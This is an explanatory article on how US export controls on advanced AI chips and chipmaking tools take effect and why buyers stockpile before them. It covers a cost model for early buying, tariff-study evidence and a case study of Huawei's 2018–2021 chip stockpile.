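# Rush orders and stockpiling ahead of chip export controls

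## How an export control takes effect, and why buyers have time to act first

An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places, users or uses without a government licence. Since 2018 the United States has tightened its controls on the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and on the machines that make those chips, mainly to keep both from China. These controls rarely come without warning, and buyers who could lose access often respond with anticipatory purchasing, which means buying more or sooner than they currently need because they expect a restriction. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei built the best-known early stockpile between 2018 and 2020. Chinese buyers have since rushed to obtain chipmaking machines, AI processors, memory and rented computing power.

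The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department responsible for goods with both civil and military uses, writes and enforces the controls. Its reasons are mainly military. In its October 2023 chip rule, BIS (2023) argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. Chipmaking machines matter because a country that has them can make the chips itself. BIS repeated this point a year later in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

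### The forms a licence requirement can take

Under a licence requirement, an exporter can still ship the goods if BIS approves. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the process. BIS reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and must decide within 90 days or refer the matter to the President. The outcome depends largely on the review policy. Most advanced chips bound for China face a "presumption of denial", which the exporter has to overcome with evidence, so a new licence requirement usually ends supply to a Chinese data centre. Buyers with headquarters in the United States or in certain partner countries get a presumption of approval for the same goods, provided no Chinese company holds a majority stake in them, according to Akin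 Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2024), a law firm's guide to the rules.

BIS can apply the licence requirement to a product or to a named user. The Commerce Control List defines controlled goods by technical thresholds. For AI chips, the main threshold is total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's peak operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot be sent specified goods without a licence, and a committee of officials from several departments decides which organisations to add.

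A third form of control depends on end use. An exporter needs a licence for goods that might otherwise ship without one if it knows they are for, say, a supercomputer in China. "Knowledge" in the regulations includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS may infer it from a seller's wilful avoidance of the facts, so not asking the customer is no defence. Since October 2022, a related control has required Americans to get a licence for some work that could support advanced chip production in China, even when they cannot determine the precise end use.

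Factories abroad make many of the most advanced chips, so controls that covered only goods made in America would achieve little. BIS therefore uses foreign direct product rules, which extend licence requirements to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. Each rule applies to a particular combination of goods, destinations and users.

The quickest way for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to impose a control is by private letter. An "is informed" letter tells a named company that specified exports now need a licence, without BIS first publishing a rule. The letter binds only its recipient, but ignoring it carries the same penalties as breaking any other licence requirement, according to BIS's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024). Customers may learn of the letter only when the supplier stops shipping.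 (BIS also sends "red flag" letters, which warn a seller that a customer may have passed goods on illegally. These require the seller to investigate but don't impose a licence requirement.) In May 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software and hardware that sales to China now needed licences, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

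### One rule from rumour to last shipment

Suppose BIS decides to require a licence for a type of etching machine that Chinese chip factories can now buy freely. A newspaper reports the plan in mid-January. The rule comes out on 1 June and runs as follows.

| Stage | Date | What may still go to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs | Mid-January to 31 May | Any of the machines; no requirement exists |
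| Announcement | 1 June | Any of the machines; the text is public but not yet in force |
| Effective date | 15 June | Any of the machines; the rule is law, but exporters need not yet comply |
| Compliance date | 15 July | Only machines already in transit |
| End of the savings clause | 14 August | None |

The buying window is the time between the first credible sign of a restriction and the moment shipments must stop. In this example it lasts six months. BIS granted only the last six weeks, and buyers had the rest because of the leak.

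Buyers often get early signs of a rule because it takes months to write and many people handle it. BIS officials told the GAO that they began work on the first big chip rule in spring 2022. They got technical help from the Department of Energy, consulted an advisory committee that includes industry representatives, and sent the draft through a review involving six other departments. In September the National Security Advisor gave a speech, which BIS later described as a preview, about keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The rule followed on 7 October. Talks with allies give buyers further warning. A US control on chipmaking machines is weak if Japanese or Dutch firms can sell equivalents, and those governments need time to agree and write their own rules.

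Sometimes companies know well in advance the date on which they may lose access. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to firms that they own by half or more, and in November it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" for a year. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, in step with a US–China trade truce, and BIS can bring the rule back without further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Affected companies can't be sure the rule will return on that date, because BIS has already moved it once. The suspension was originally due to end on 9 November 2026, and BIS extended it four days before then.

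An export control may be announced, take effect and require compliance on the same day or on different days. Exporters must comply from the effective date unless BIS sets a separate compliance date. BIS released its main October 2023 chip rule on the 17th and made nearly all of it effective on 17 November. Its December 2024 rule took effect on the day of release, 2 December, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with most of the new controls on machines and memory.

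A grace period is a stated time after the announcement during which some shipments may continue on the old terms. BIS has made some grace periods more generous than others; in 2020 it gave Huawei's suppliers 120 days for chips already in production. A general licence can also let some sales continue after the control is in force, because it authorises a whole class of transactions without individual applications. The Congressional Research Service cites both the slow drafting of rules and the use of general licences as reasons Chinese firms may be able to stockpile.

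The last step is the savings clause, which lets goods already in transit complete their journey by a set deadline. The clause usually defines transit by where the goods physically are. A rule of April 2024, for example, covered goods on the dock for loading, on a lighter (a barge that carries cargo out to a ship), aboard an exporting carrier or on the way to a port of export, but only if they were moving under actual orders. The December 2024 clause was narrower. It covered goods en route aboard a carrier on 6 January 2025, and they had to arrive by 3 February, 63 days after the rule's release.

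A signed contract therefore gives a buyer little protection on its own. A clause of this sort does not cover a machine that is still half-built in the supplier's factory on the cut-off date, even if the customer has ordered and paid for it. This is why buyers place rush orders, requesting fast delivery so that the goods ship before a restriction applies.

### Why the length of the window is usually a choice

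Most US agencies could not act this fast. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, issues a final version and then waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. If chip controls had to follow this process, buyers would have many months to stock up before each one took effect.

Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which appears as section 4821 in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, exempts export control functions from sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706 of title 5, with two listed exceptions. Section 553 contains the requirements for notice, comment and delayed effect. BIS relied on the exemption again when it extended the Affiliates Rule suspension, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Sections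 701 to 706 govern court review of agency decisions, so exporters also have little prospect of delaying a control by suing over procedure. The President must still tell a Senate committee and a House committee in advance about proposed changes to the regulations, and explain them, but the section sets no minimum notice period.

BIS has used this freedom mostly to issue interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented and which it may revise afterwards. It told the GAO that it chose this form for the three main chip rules of 2022 and 2023 partly to avoid stockpiling. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power followed the same pattern and was due to take effect three days after its release, going by the dates in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

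The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can move more slowly. It still publishes some proposals for comment, and it did so routinely in an earlier reform that moved goods from the State Department's stricter arms-export rules to its own. Those goods were already controlled, so the delay didn't give buyers a chance to stock up free of restrictions. Delaying a new control does leave buyers free to order in the meantime. When companies asked for longer lead times after October 2022, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese users substantial time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts for future supercomputers. It didn't estimate how much they would have bought, but its reasoning is hard to fault, because a factory that needs a machine and knows when it will become unavailable has a strong reason to order it before then.

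Exporters told the GAO that interim final rules left them no time to understand the requirements before BIS could enforce them, and some stopped exporting altogether until they knew what was still legal. BIS acknowledged that longer delays reduce confusion and improve compliance, and in October 2023 it set a 30-day delay for most provisions. Buyers therefore usually get a long window either because BIS decided to tolerate some early buying to keep trade orderly, or because they heard about the rule before it was published.

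### Early buying, rush orders, redesigned chips and diversion

Ordinary early buying is lawful if the goods arrive before any licence requirement exists. *Part 764*, the enforcement chapter of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations, forbids transactions made "with intent to evade" the rules. It is difficult to see how a buyer could evade a requirement that does not yet apply, although in theory someone could stretch the phrase to cover a buyer racing a deadline. When BIS discussed stockpiling in 2023, it responded by giving less notice.

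Rush orders inside a grace period are also lawful, provided the goods move by the stated dates and the paperwork is true. Savings clauses depend on actual orders and shipping dates, so a company that backdated an order to qualify would be making a false statement in connection with an export, which is itself a violation.

Sellers can also respond lawfully by redesigning their products. BIS and an industry association told the GAO that after the 2022 rule, companies designed chips with slightly lower performance so that they would not need a licence. Nvidia and AMD, the American designers of AI processors, did this for Chinese customers. BIS can respond by moving the threshold, as it did in October 2023. It also created what lawyers in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) call a "gray zone" for chips that comply with the new limits but "contravene the original intention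 of the rule". Exporters of certain chips must now notify BIS before selling them to China, and BIS has up to 25 days to say whether the sale needs a licence. By late 2024 it had received 66 notifications.

Critics often group this lawful conduct with crime. An analysis carried by The Republic of Agora (2024) counts stockpiling equipment before rules take effect among China's "circumvention efforts", alongside overseas shell companies and lies to suppliers about end use. The Congressional Research Service discusses redesigned chips as workarounds. Critics are concerned with the result, because the controls exist to limit China's computing power, and a chip that arrived the day before the deadline trains a model as well as one smuggled in a year later. Exporters reply that BIS publishes dates and thresholds so that firms can know what they may sell, and that a firm that stays within them has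 complied. That seems right as a defence of the firms, but it doesn't make the control more effective. Since BIS cannot punish lawful sales, its main remedy is to write tighter dates and thresholds.

Diversion means unlawfully sending controlled goods to a forbidden user, use or country, often through an intermediary. Not only the exporter is liable. Anyone who buys, stores, transports or finances an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur also commits a violation, as does anyone who aids or conspires in one. Wilful offenders face fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

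The same chips can be stockpiled legally in one transaction and diverted illegally in a later one, because US rules also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. A distributor in Shenzhen might legally import a thousand processors in May, before a licence requirement takes effect in June, and then need US permission to sell them in July to a company in the same city that is on the Entity List.

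## When buying early pays, and how much to buy

A buyer who expects export controls has to weigh the cost of holding chips before they are needed against the risk of paying far more later or not getting them at all. The holding cost grows with every month the chips sit unused, so even a nervous buyer reaches a point where more stock isn't worth buying.

### A small model of the decision

Let h be the yearly cost of holding a chip, as a share of its price. This cost covers the capital tied up, storage, and the value the chip loses as better ones appear. Let p be the chance of a lasting cut-off, and let s be the cost of a substitute after the cut-off, as a multiple of the chip's price today.

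Set today's price at 1 and assume it stays there if no control arrives. A buyer who needs a chip in t months can buy now, at a total cost of 1 + h × t/12. A buyer who waits pays 1 if there is no cut-off and s if there is one, which averages 1 + p(s − 1). Buying early is therefore cheaper when

p(s − 1) > h × t/12.

Buying early is worthwhile for chips needed up to t = 12p(s − 1)/h months ahead, which is about 17 months when h = 0.35, p = 0.5 and s = 2. At those values, the expected saving of 0.50 exceeds the holding cost of 0.35 for a chip needed in a year, but not the 0.70 for one needed in two years.

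The table keeps h at 0.35 and shows how many months of supply are worth buying for other values of p and s.

| Chance of a lasting cut-off (p) | Substitute costs 1.5 times today's price | 2 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 25% | 4 | 9 | 17 |
| 50% | 9 | 17 | 34 |
| 90% | 15 | 31 | 62 |

These figures are illustrative, and the largest shouldn't be taken literally, because at 35% a year the cost of holding a chip exceeds its purchase price after about 34 months. But the table shows that a fairly unlikely cut-off can justify a large purchase if the substitute is expensive enough. For example, a 25% chance of paying triple supports as much stock as a 50% chance of paying double.

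How long an interruption lasts also matters, because a short one hurts only buyers who need chips before it ends. Some have been short. In April 2025, for example, the US government blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, but within months it signalled that it would license them.

### Plausible values for AI chips

In November 2025, an h of 0.35 looked about right. Companies generally expected servers to stay useful for three to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU depreciation could be the next big crisis coming for AI hyperscalers*, and analysts feared that Nvidia's yearly releases would shorten that. A server that loses value evenly over three to five years loses 20% to 33% of its original value each year, and interest and storage add to that.

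Then older chips stopped losing value. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cited figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that by October 2026, rents had risen since January by 160% for Nvidia's H200 and 35% for the older H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent. Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* reported that the data firm Silicon Data put the resale price of the newer B200 at 158% of its original price. If a buyer expects chips to keep their value, h includes only interest and storage. At h = 0.10, the central example justifies buying 60 months of supply, though the buyer would run out of cash or warehouse space long before that.

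A cut-off can itself hold up the value of a stockpile, because the better chips that would have made it obsolete no longer arrive. Inside China, rents for the A100 and the A800, a version Nvidia made for Chinese customers, rose together in September 2026, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a bulletin from the price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market. It also carried an offer of an H100 server at 3.4 million yuan, when the highest rent for such a machine was 85,000 yuan a month. A buyer at that price who rented the server out straight away would take in 30% of the price each year before running costs, which would cover most of an h of 0.35. (SMM cautioned that one offer can't establish a market price.)

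The value of s depends on what the buyer needs. For the most powerful chips, the best guide is the price on the grey market, outside the maker's authorised channels. In July 2025 a rack of eight B200 chips cost about 50% more in China than in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. By April 2026 a server with eight of the newer B300 chips cost about $1 million in China and $550,000 in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Late in 2026 the Chinese price was around $3 million. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, put this at 2.5 to 4 times the American price, while Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for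 sale in China* put it at five to six times. The reports differ mainly on the American price. Both multiples probably understate s, because Nvidia does not service diverted machines.

For less demanding work, s can be close to 1. In September 2026 a supplier offered a cluster built on Huawei's 910C processor for 66,000 yuan per unit per month, compared with 69,000 for Nvidia's H800, according to SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*. Rents for the H800 were also falling. Similar rents don't prove the machines are equally useful, but a buyer content with that class of chip had much less reason to hoard than one who needed B300s.

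### What importers did when tariffs threatened

Most of what researchers know about buying early comes from studying tariffs, which are taxes on imports. Customs records show what firms bought each month, and the size of a threatened tariff is often public.

In *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (2019), Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian studied US imports from China in the 1990s. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress voted each summer on whether to end China's access to normal US tariffs. Ending it would have made tariffs about ten times higher on average. Congress never did, but importers faced the risk at roughly the same time every year.

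Their inventory model describes importers who pay a fixed cost for each order, wait a month for delivery and cannot predict demand exactly. Each firm lets its stock fall to a lower limit, then orders enough to reach an upper one. When a tariff might rise next month, the firm reorders while it still has more stock than usual, and it orders more. If the tariff doesn't rise, the firm has plenty of stock and buys little until it runs down. In simulations with a possible 10% tariff, imports began to climb only two to three months before the decision.

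Real importers behaved similarly. Alessandria and colleagues compared products facing large possible tariff increases with those facing small ones. To remove ordinary seasonal patterns, they also used US imports from other countries, Chinese exports to Europe and trade after 2001, when the threat had ended. Imports of the more exposed products rose from May, peaked in June and fell to a low around the turn of the year. In the published version, Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian (2024) put the swing from peak to trough at 62% of the possible tariff change, so imports of a product facing a possible 10% increase swung by about 6%. The swing was about twice as large for goods that are easy to store as for other goods.

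The perceived risk was small. Alessandria and colleagues found that their simulated importers behaved like the real ones when the probability was set at about 3.2% a year. An earlier estimate by Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão, based on firms' decisions to enter the US market, was about 13%. With the lower figure (p = 0.032), a possible tariff of 31% and h = 0.35, the simple rule above gives an early purchase of about ten days' supply. Actual imports showed a similar increase. For the median product, imports averaged over three months peaked about 8% above their earlier level, which is roughly a week's worth.

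The simple rule leaves out the value of waiting for news. An importer who orders early and then sees no tariff has paid the ordering cost sooner than necessary. Alessandria and colleagues found that a small but certain tariff rise would have produced a swing of 0.79 times the tariff change, compared with 0.62 for an uncertain rise of the same expected size.

Firms start earlier when they get a longer warning. In *Tariff Front-Running*, Carreras-Valle and Lee (2026) matched shipping records to the accounts of 5,776 US importers around the tariffs of 2018 and 2019. Imports began to rise about four quarters before a firm's first tariff increase, roughly when the government opened its formal investigations. One quarter before the increase, affected firms were importing 8.9% more than unaffected ones and holding 2.7% more inventory. The affected firms also began to buy the same products from countries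 that the tariffs would not cover. But imports of the last large group of Chinese goods, mostly clothing, shoes and televisions, showed little stockpiling before the tariff arrived.

### Why a ban is different

A tariff puts a ceiling on s, because an importer facing a 25% rate can always pay the extra 25% and carry on. Under a ban, the price depends on what alternatives the buyer can find. If none works, a factory or data centre may have to stop expanding, so even a small p can justify a large stock.

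A ban also lengthens the period a buyer has to plan for. Firms in the tariff study held three to four months of imports, and Alessandria and colleagues concluded that policy beyond that window barely affected their orders, because they could always reorder later. A buyer facing a chip ban may never be able to reorder, so its stock has to last until a substitute is ready. Huawei faced this problem before 2020. Electronics firms also face it when a manufacturer discontinues a part, and they respond with a "lifetime buy", a single purchase meant to cover all future production and repairs.

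The date a substitute arrives therefore matters as much as its price. If a Chinese chip of equal quality will be on sale in a year, a 17-month stockpile of foreign chips is five months too large. The buyer can also bring that date forward by spending on research. *Optimal management of strategic reserves of nonrenewable natural resources* (Bahel, 2011), a theoretical study of an oil importer under threat of embargo, showed that the incentive to develop a substitute grows as the reserve runs down. Applied to chips, this suggests that a large stockpile gives domestic research more time but also makes it less urgent.

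Evidence on actual bans is mixed. Afesorgbor (2019), in *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade*, compared threatened with imposed sanctions between 1960 and 2009. Threats raised trade between the two sides and imposed sanctions cut it, and he suggested stockpiling as the likely reason. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Threat of Sanctions*, found the reverse in Russia. After April 2022, Russian imports of goods that were later sanctioned fell many months before the sanctions applied. Imports of goods merely at risk of sanctions also fell, accounting for two-thirds of the roughly $36 billion in imports that Russia lost through the later escalation.

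Sellers may explain the difference, because buying early requires someone willing to sell. Many Western firms had reasons to leave Russia in 2022 regardless of what was on the next sanctions list. American chip companies have generally wanted to keep their Chinese customers, which makes a rush more likely.

### What stops buyers from hoarding more

Suppliers may have no extra chips to sell, because factories cannot add much output within a buying window of a few months. Buyers then compete for the existing supply and push up its price. If the rush raises today's price by 20%, the expected saving in the central example drops from 0.50 to 0.30, and the amount worth buying falls from 17 months of supply to about 10.

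Early buying also takes cash. A company that spends $1 billion a year on processors would need about $1.4 billion at once for 17 months of supply, and lenders may charge more as the stock grows. Riker (2019) simulated how importers respond to such costs in *Import Stockpiling and Anticipated Tariff Changes*, written at the US International Trade Commission. With storage at 5% of the goods' value and interest at 5%, an expected 25% tariff led importers to stockpile about 15% of what they brought in after the announcement. They stockpiled nothing when the tariff was only 10%, or when storage cost 20%.

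Obsolescence is harder to budget for, because the buyer has to guess it in advance. Someone who stockpiled chips in late 2025 on the usual assumptions about depreciation would have found in 2026 that they held their value better than expected. They could just as easily have lost value faster than expected, and a firm with a three-year stock of old processors would then be competing against rivals with cheaper and faster ones.

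Finally, to use its processors, a firm also needs high-bandwidth memory (which sits beside the processor and feeds it data), networking equipment, cooling and electricity. A firm with 17 months of processor dies (the bare chips before packaging) and six months of memory can build AI servers for only six months. For this reason, *Optimizing Lifetime Buy Quantities to Minimize Lifecycle Cost*, a thesis on discontinued electronic parts, treats the final purchases of different parts as decisions that affect one another. Some of what a data centre needs, such as grid electricity, cannot be stockpiled. In September 2026, SMM identified power supply as a key constraint on Chinese computing because grid construction could not keep up with the machines.

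### The seller's gamble

An expected ban brings a seller more orders, but it may also leave the seller with chips it can no longer deliver to the customers who ordered them. Let p be the chance that the market closes before delivery, c the cost of making a chip, and v the price the chip would fetch elsewhere, with c and v measured as shares of the original selling price. Building the chip for that market pays when (1 − p) + pv is greater than c. If c is 0.5 and v is only 0.1, because the maker designed the chip for one country, building pays only while p is below about 56%. If c is still 0.5 but v is 0.8, building pays at any p.

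Sellers of widely wanted chips are fairly safe because they can find other buyers. After the US rule of November 2026 on rented computing power, data centre operators in South-East Asia put unusually large numbers of B300 systems up for sale, according to a Goldman Sachs note that Freedom Bunker quoted. Hourly rents for the B300 in the United States fell by only about 7% between October and late November. A chip made only for China can't be sold elsewhere, and government approval doesn't remove the risk. As of April 2026, the US and Chinese governments had both cleared Nvidia's H200 for sale to China, but none had shipped because the two governments still disagreed over the conditions.

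As a cut-off becomes more likely, buyers want more stock, but sellers have less reason to start making goods that will take months to finish, which can limit the rush. Buyers can solve this by prepaying, but they then take on the risk and tie up their cash for even longer.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Early buying also distorts the import figures people use to judge a control. Suppose Chinese firms normally import 1,000 processors a month and install them at once. They learn of a coming ban, import 2,000 a month for six months, and store the extra 1,000 each month. When the ban begins, imports fall from 2,000 a month to zero, but the firms can keep installing 1,000 a month from storage for another six months. During that time, the ban doesn't reduce their computing power, despite the steep drop in imports.

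Economists have measured the same error with tariff cuts, where firms postpone purchases instead of advancing them. The North American Free Trade Agreement lowered many US tariffs on Mexican goods in steps, which took effect on 1 January and were known to importers well in advance. In an early draft of their study, Khan and Khederlarian (2018) found that a coming cut of one percentage point reduced imports by about 6% in November and December, and that imports jumped by 12% in the first months after the cut. Firms used their inventories in the meantime. Anyone comparing December with January would have attributed these delayed purchases to the lower tariff. In the later version, *How Does Trade Respond to Anticipated Tariff Changes?*, Khan and Khederlarian (2021) estimated how much of the imported goods firms used, and found that yearly imports responded 56% more than use did.

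The gap between the fall in imports and the fall in use can be even wider when firms stockpile before a tariff increase. In Riker's simulation of a 25% tariff, imports fell by 46% when firms had stockpiled and by 28% when high storage costs had prevented it. His figures imply that customers' use of imported goods fell by only about 19% in the stockpiling case, because stored goods replaced some of the missing imports. In Carreras-Valle and Lee's model, imports likewise appear about twice as sensitive to a tariff when firms see it coming.

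A fairer test of a chip control would count imports from before the buying window opened and subtract whatever buyers added to their stocks. Customs data show imports, but few companies publish how many processors they have in storage. Similarly, a chipmaker's record sales to China in the quarter before a rule include some of the next year's demand, so the fall that follows exaggerates how much the rule has cost the company.

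## Huawei's stockpile and the 120-day grace period, 2018 to 2021

Although Huawei is privately owned, it publishes audited annual accounts that split its inventories into raw materials, unfinished work and finished goods. Outsiders can use these to measure the monetary value of its stockpile from 2018 to 2020, but Huawei does not publish how many chips it has in storage. Most information about particular chips comes from press reports that rely on unnamed sources.

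### Warnings and reprieves, 2018 to early 2020

Huawei saw how damaging a cut-off could be after April 2018, when BIS banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a smaller Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for breaking a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks and recovered only after the US government lifted the ban in July. A US law signed in August barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's equipment, and in December Canadian police arrested the company's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States.

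Huawei's inventories grew by 33% in 2018, from 72.4 billion yuan to 96.5 billion (about $14 billion), outpacing its revenue, which grew by 19.5%. The company was expanding fast and preparing to sell 5G networks, so it would have needed more parts anyway.

On 16 May 2019 BIS put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the Entity List, and it added 46 more affiliates in August. It also issued a temporary general licence and kept renewing it. By March 2020 the government had granted a "fifth reprieve" (Barrett, 2020, *Huawei blames U.S. ban for $12 billion in lost revenue last year*), which ran to 15 May (TechNode). That day the Commerce Department extended the licence again, to 13 August (Akin Gump, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items*).

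The licence mainly covered the upkeep of networks and phones already in use. Huawei kept getting chips for new products mainly because the Entity List applied only to goods under US jurisdiction. A chip made in Taiwan usually fell outside the list's restrictions if controlled American content made up no more than 25% of the chip's value, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the contract manufacturer of the processors Huawei designed, could keep supplying them. American firms also found that they could lawfully ship some of their own foreign-made chips. Huawei's chairman said the company spent $18.7 billion with US companies in 2019, TechNode reported.

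The stockpile grew most in 2019. Huawei's annual report for that year shows that inventories rose by 73.4%, to 167.4 billion yuan (about $24 billion). If they had grown only as fast as revenue, they would have reached about 115 billion yuan. The difference of 52 billion yuan (roughly $7.5 billion) is a crude estimate of Huawei's stockpiling. It is probably too high for chips alone, because finished goods accounted for more than a third of the increase in inventories. Some of these may have been phones that were hard to sell abroad, since Google had withdrawn its apps from new Huawei models after the Entity List decision.

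The table shows Huawei's stock through 2021, with money in billions of yuan. Huawei reported stock equal to 77 days of sales, valued at cost, in 2018 and 111 days in 2019. The later figures were calculated with the same formula from the accounts in Huawei's 2021 annual report.

| Year | Inventories at year end | Of which raw materials | Days of sales in stock | Write-downs | Operating cash flow |
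|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 96.5 | 35.4 | 77 | under 0.1 | 74.7 |
| 2019 | 167.4 | 58.5 | 111 | 3.8 | 91.4 |
| 2020 | 167.7 | 89.2 | 107 | 11.3 | 35.2 |
| 2021 | 161.3 | 91.6 | 176 | 1.4 | 59.7 |

Huawei's total inventories barely changed in 2020, but its stock of raw materials, the category most likely to include purchased chips, rose by 31 billion yuan. Its stock of finished goods fell by 18 billion yuan.

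### The rule of 15 May 2020

BIS closed the gap by extending the foreign direct product rule to Huawei. *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), published in the Federal Register, covered chips that a foreign factory made to a Huawei design if the factory depended on equipment, including testing equipment, derived from certain US technology or software. The rule applied to TSMC and practically every other advanced foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), provided the foundry knew the chips were going to Huawei or a listed affiliate.

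The rule took effect on 15 May, the day BIS announced it and four days before it appeared in the Federal Register. However, it included an unusually generous savings clause that let foundries ship chips without a licence until 14 September if production had started before 15 May. That is 122 days, which most accounts round to 120.

The clause covered only chips already in production. If TSMC had accepted an order on 14 May but had not begun making the chips, the clause did not cover them. Press reports often said, wrongly, that Huawei could receive whatever it had already ordered. Huawei also could not use the 120 days to place new orders. It could only press its suppliers to finish the chips they had begun and ship them in time.

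The rule also had a large gap because it covered only chips made to Huawei's designs. Huawei could still buy standard processors from other designers, such as Taiwan's MediaTek, even if TSMC made them. On 10 August, Fortune quoted an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint who suspected that MediaTek would ship Huawei many more processors and thought it was less exposed to US intervention.

A week later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened the rule to cover ready-made chips. Its notice, *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), also ended the temporary general licence. BIS would now generally refuse licences for Huawei unless the goods could support only equipment below the 5G level, according to US Trade Monitor's *Expansion of U.S. Huawei Restrictions* (2020). The law firm Paul Hastings concluded in *Commerce Simplifies—but Expands—the Foreign Direct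 Product Rule for Huawei* that BIS was trying to cut Huawei off from any chip with a link to US software or technology.

This time the grace period was much shorter. Certain foreign-made goods already in production on 17 August could still ship until the same deadline of 14 September. That gave suppliers of ready-made chips 28 days, which is too short to make an advanced chip from scratch. But Huawei had been able to buy ready-made chips freely during the three months between the two rules.

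### What reached Huawei before the deadline

Huawei reportedly placed a last large order just before the May rule. Park's *Huawei Focuses on Semiconductor Stockpiling During US Sanctions Grace Period* cites Taiwanese media reports that the order was worth $700 million and covered chips made with TSMC's 7-nanometre and newer 5-nanometre processes. An industry expert told China's Global Times that this was about half a year's supply.

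That estimate is hard to believe if it refers to everything Huawei bought from TSMC. TSMC's revenue in 2019 was about $34.6 billion, and *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* (Frumusanu, 2020) put Huawei's share at 23%. At that rate, $700 million would buy about one month of chips, or two months if the true share was half as large. The expert may have had particular chips in mind. It is unclear how much of the order TSMC delivered, because chips ordered in the second week of May had very little time to enter production before the cut-off.

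On the day of the rule, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that TSMC had stopped taking Huawei's orders. TSMC called this a rumour. In July it confirmed that it had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and planned to ship nothing to Huawei after 14 September.

There is better evidence for base-station chips. A Bloomberg story, carried in Arise News' *Huawei Hoarded 5G Chips Before Trump Sanctions, Says Bloomberg*, described how TSMC began raising output in late 2019 of Huawei's Tiangang chip, the most important component of a 5G base station, the radio equipment that connects phones to the network. TSMC shipped more than 2 million of the chips before the September deadline. At one point the orders were so large that TSMC executives wondered whether they had underestimated world demand. Bloomberg attributed all of this to unnamed people, and both companies declined to comment,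 but Huawei's chairman said publicly that its stock for communications equipment was "sufficient".

Huawei had less success with phone processors. According to press reports in late 2020, it had ordered about 15 million of its newest model, the Kirin 9000, and received about 8.8 million. Taiwanese media also reported it had chartered a cargo plane to collect the last chips from Taiwan. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources. The charter is at least plausible, because under the savings clause, finished chips still in Taiwan on 15 September would have needed a licence.

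Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said publicly in August that production of the company's high-end Kirin chips would stop on 15 September and that they might be the last of their kind.

### What the stockpile cost

Huawei's operating cash flow fell by 61.5% in 2020, to 35.2 billion yuan ($5.4 billion). Barrett (2021), in *Huawei’s plan to stockpile chips didn’t pay off*, blamed the rush to buy chips. That is probably right, but much of the buying had happened a year earlier. Total inventories barely grew in 2020, as the table shows, while the amount Huawei owed its suppliers fell from 142.2 billion yuan to 79.0 billion.

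In 2019 Huawei's debt to suppliers had risen by 45 billion yuan, equal to nearly two-thirds of the growth in inventories. So Huawei appears to have built much of the stockpile on credit in 2019 and paid for it in 2020. The debt may also have fallen because Huawei lost several major suppliers in September 2020 and, unable to place new orders with them, had fewer unpaid bills. Its business was still generating cash. Operating cash flow before changes in stock, debts and other working balances rose from 88.5 billion yuan to 97.8 billion.

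Few companies could have paid for such a stockpile as easily as Huawei. At the end of 2019 it had 371 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments, more than twice the value of its inventory. A year later it still had 357 billion. It also borrowed more, at rates of around 4%, partly for what it called "business continuity".

The larger loss came from parts Huawei could not use. From 2019 to 2021 it wrote down inventories by 16.5 billion yuan, about a tenth of the stock it had held at the end of 2019. In 2018 it had written down 5 million yuan. The company linked the write-downs to the US restrictions, which had left it with materials and goods it might not be able to use in production. At the end of 2020 it had also set aside 15.4 billion yuan for losses on purchase contracts it could not cancel, but it reversed 3.7 billion of this in 2021.

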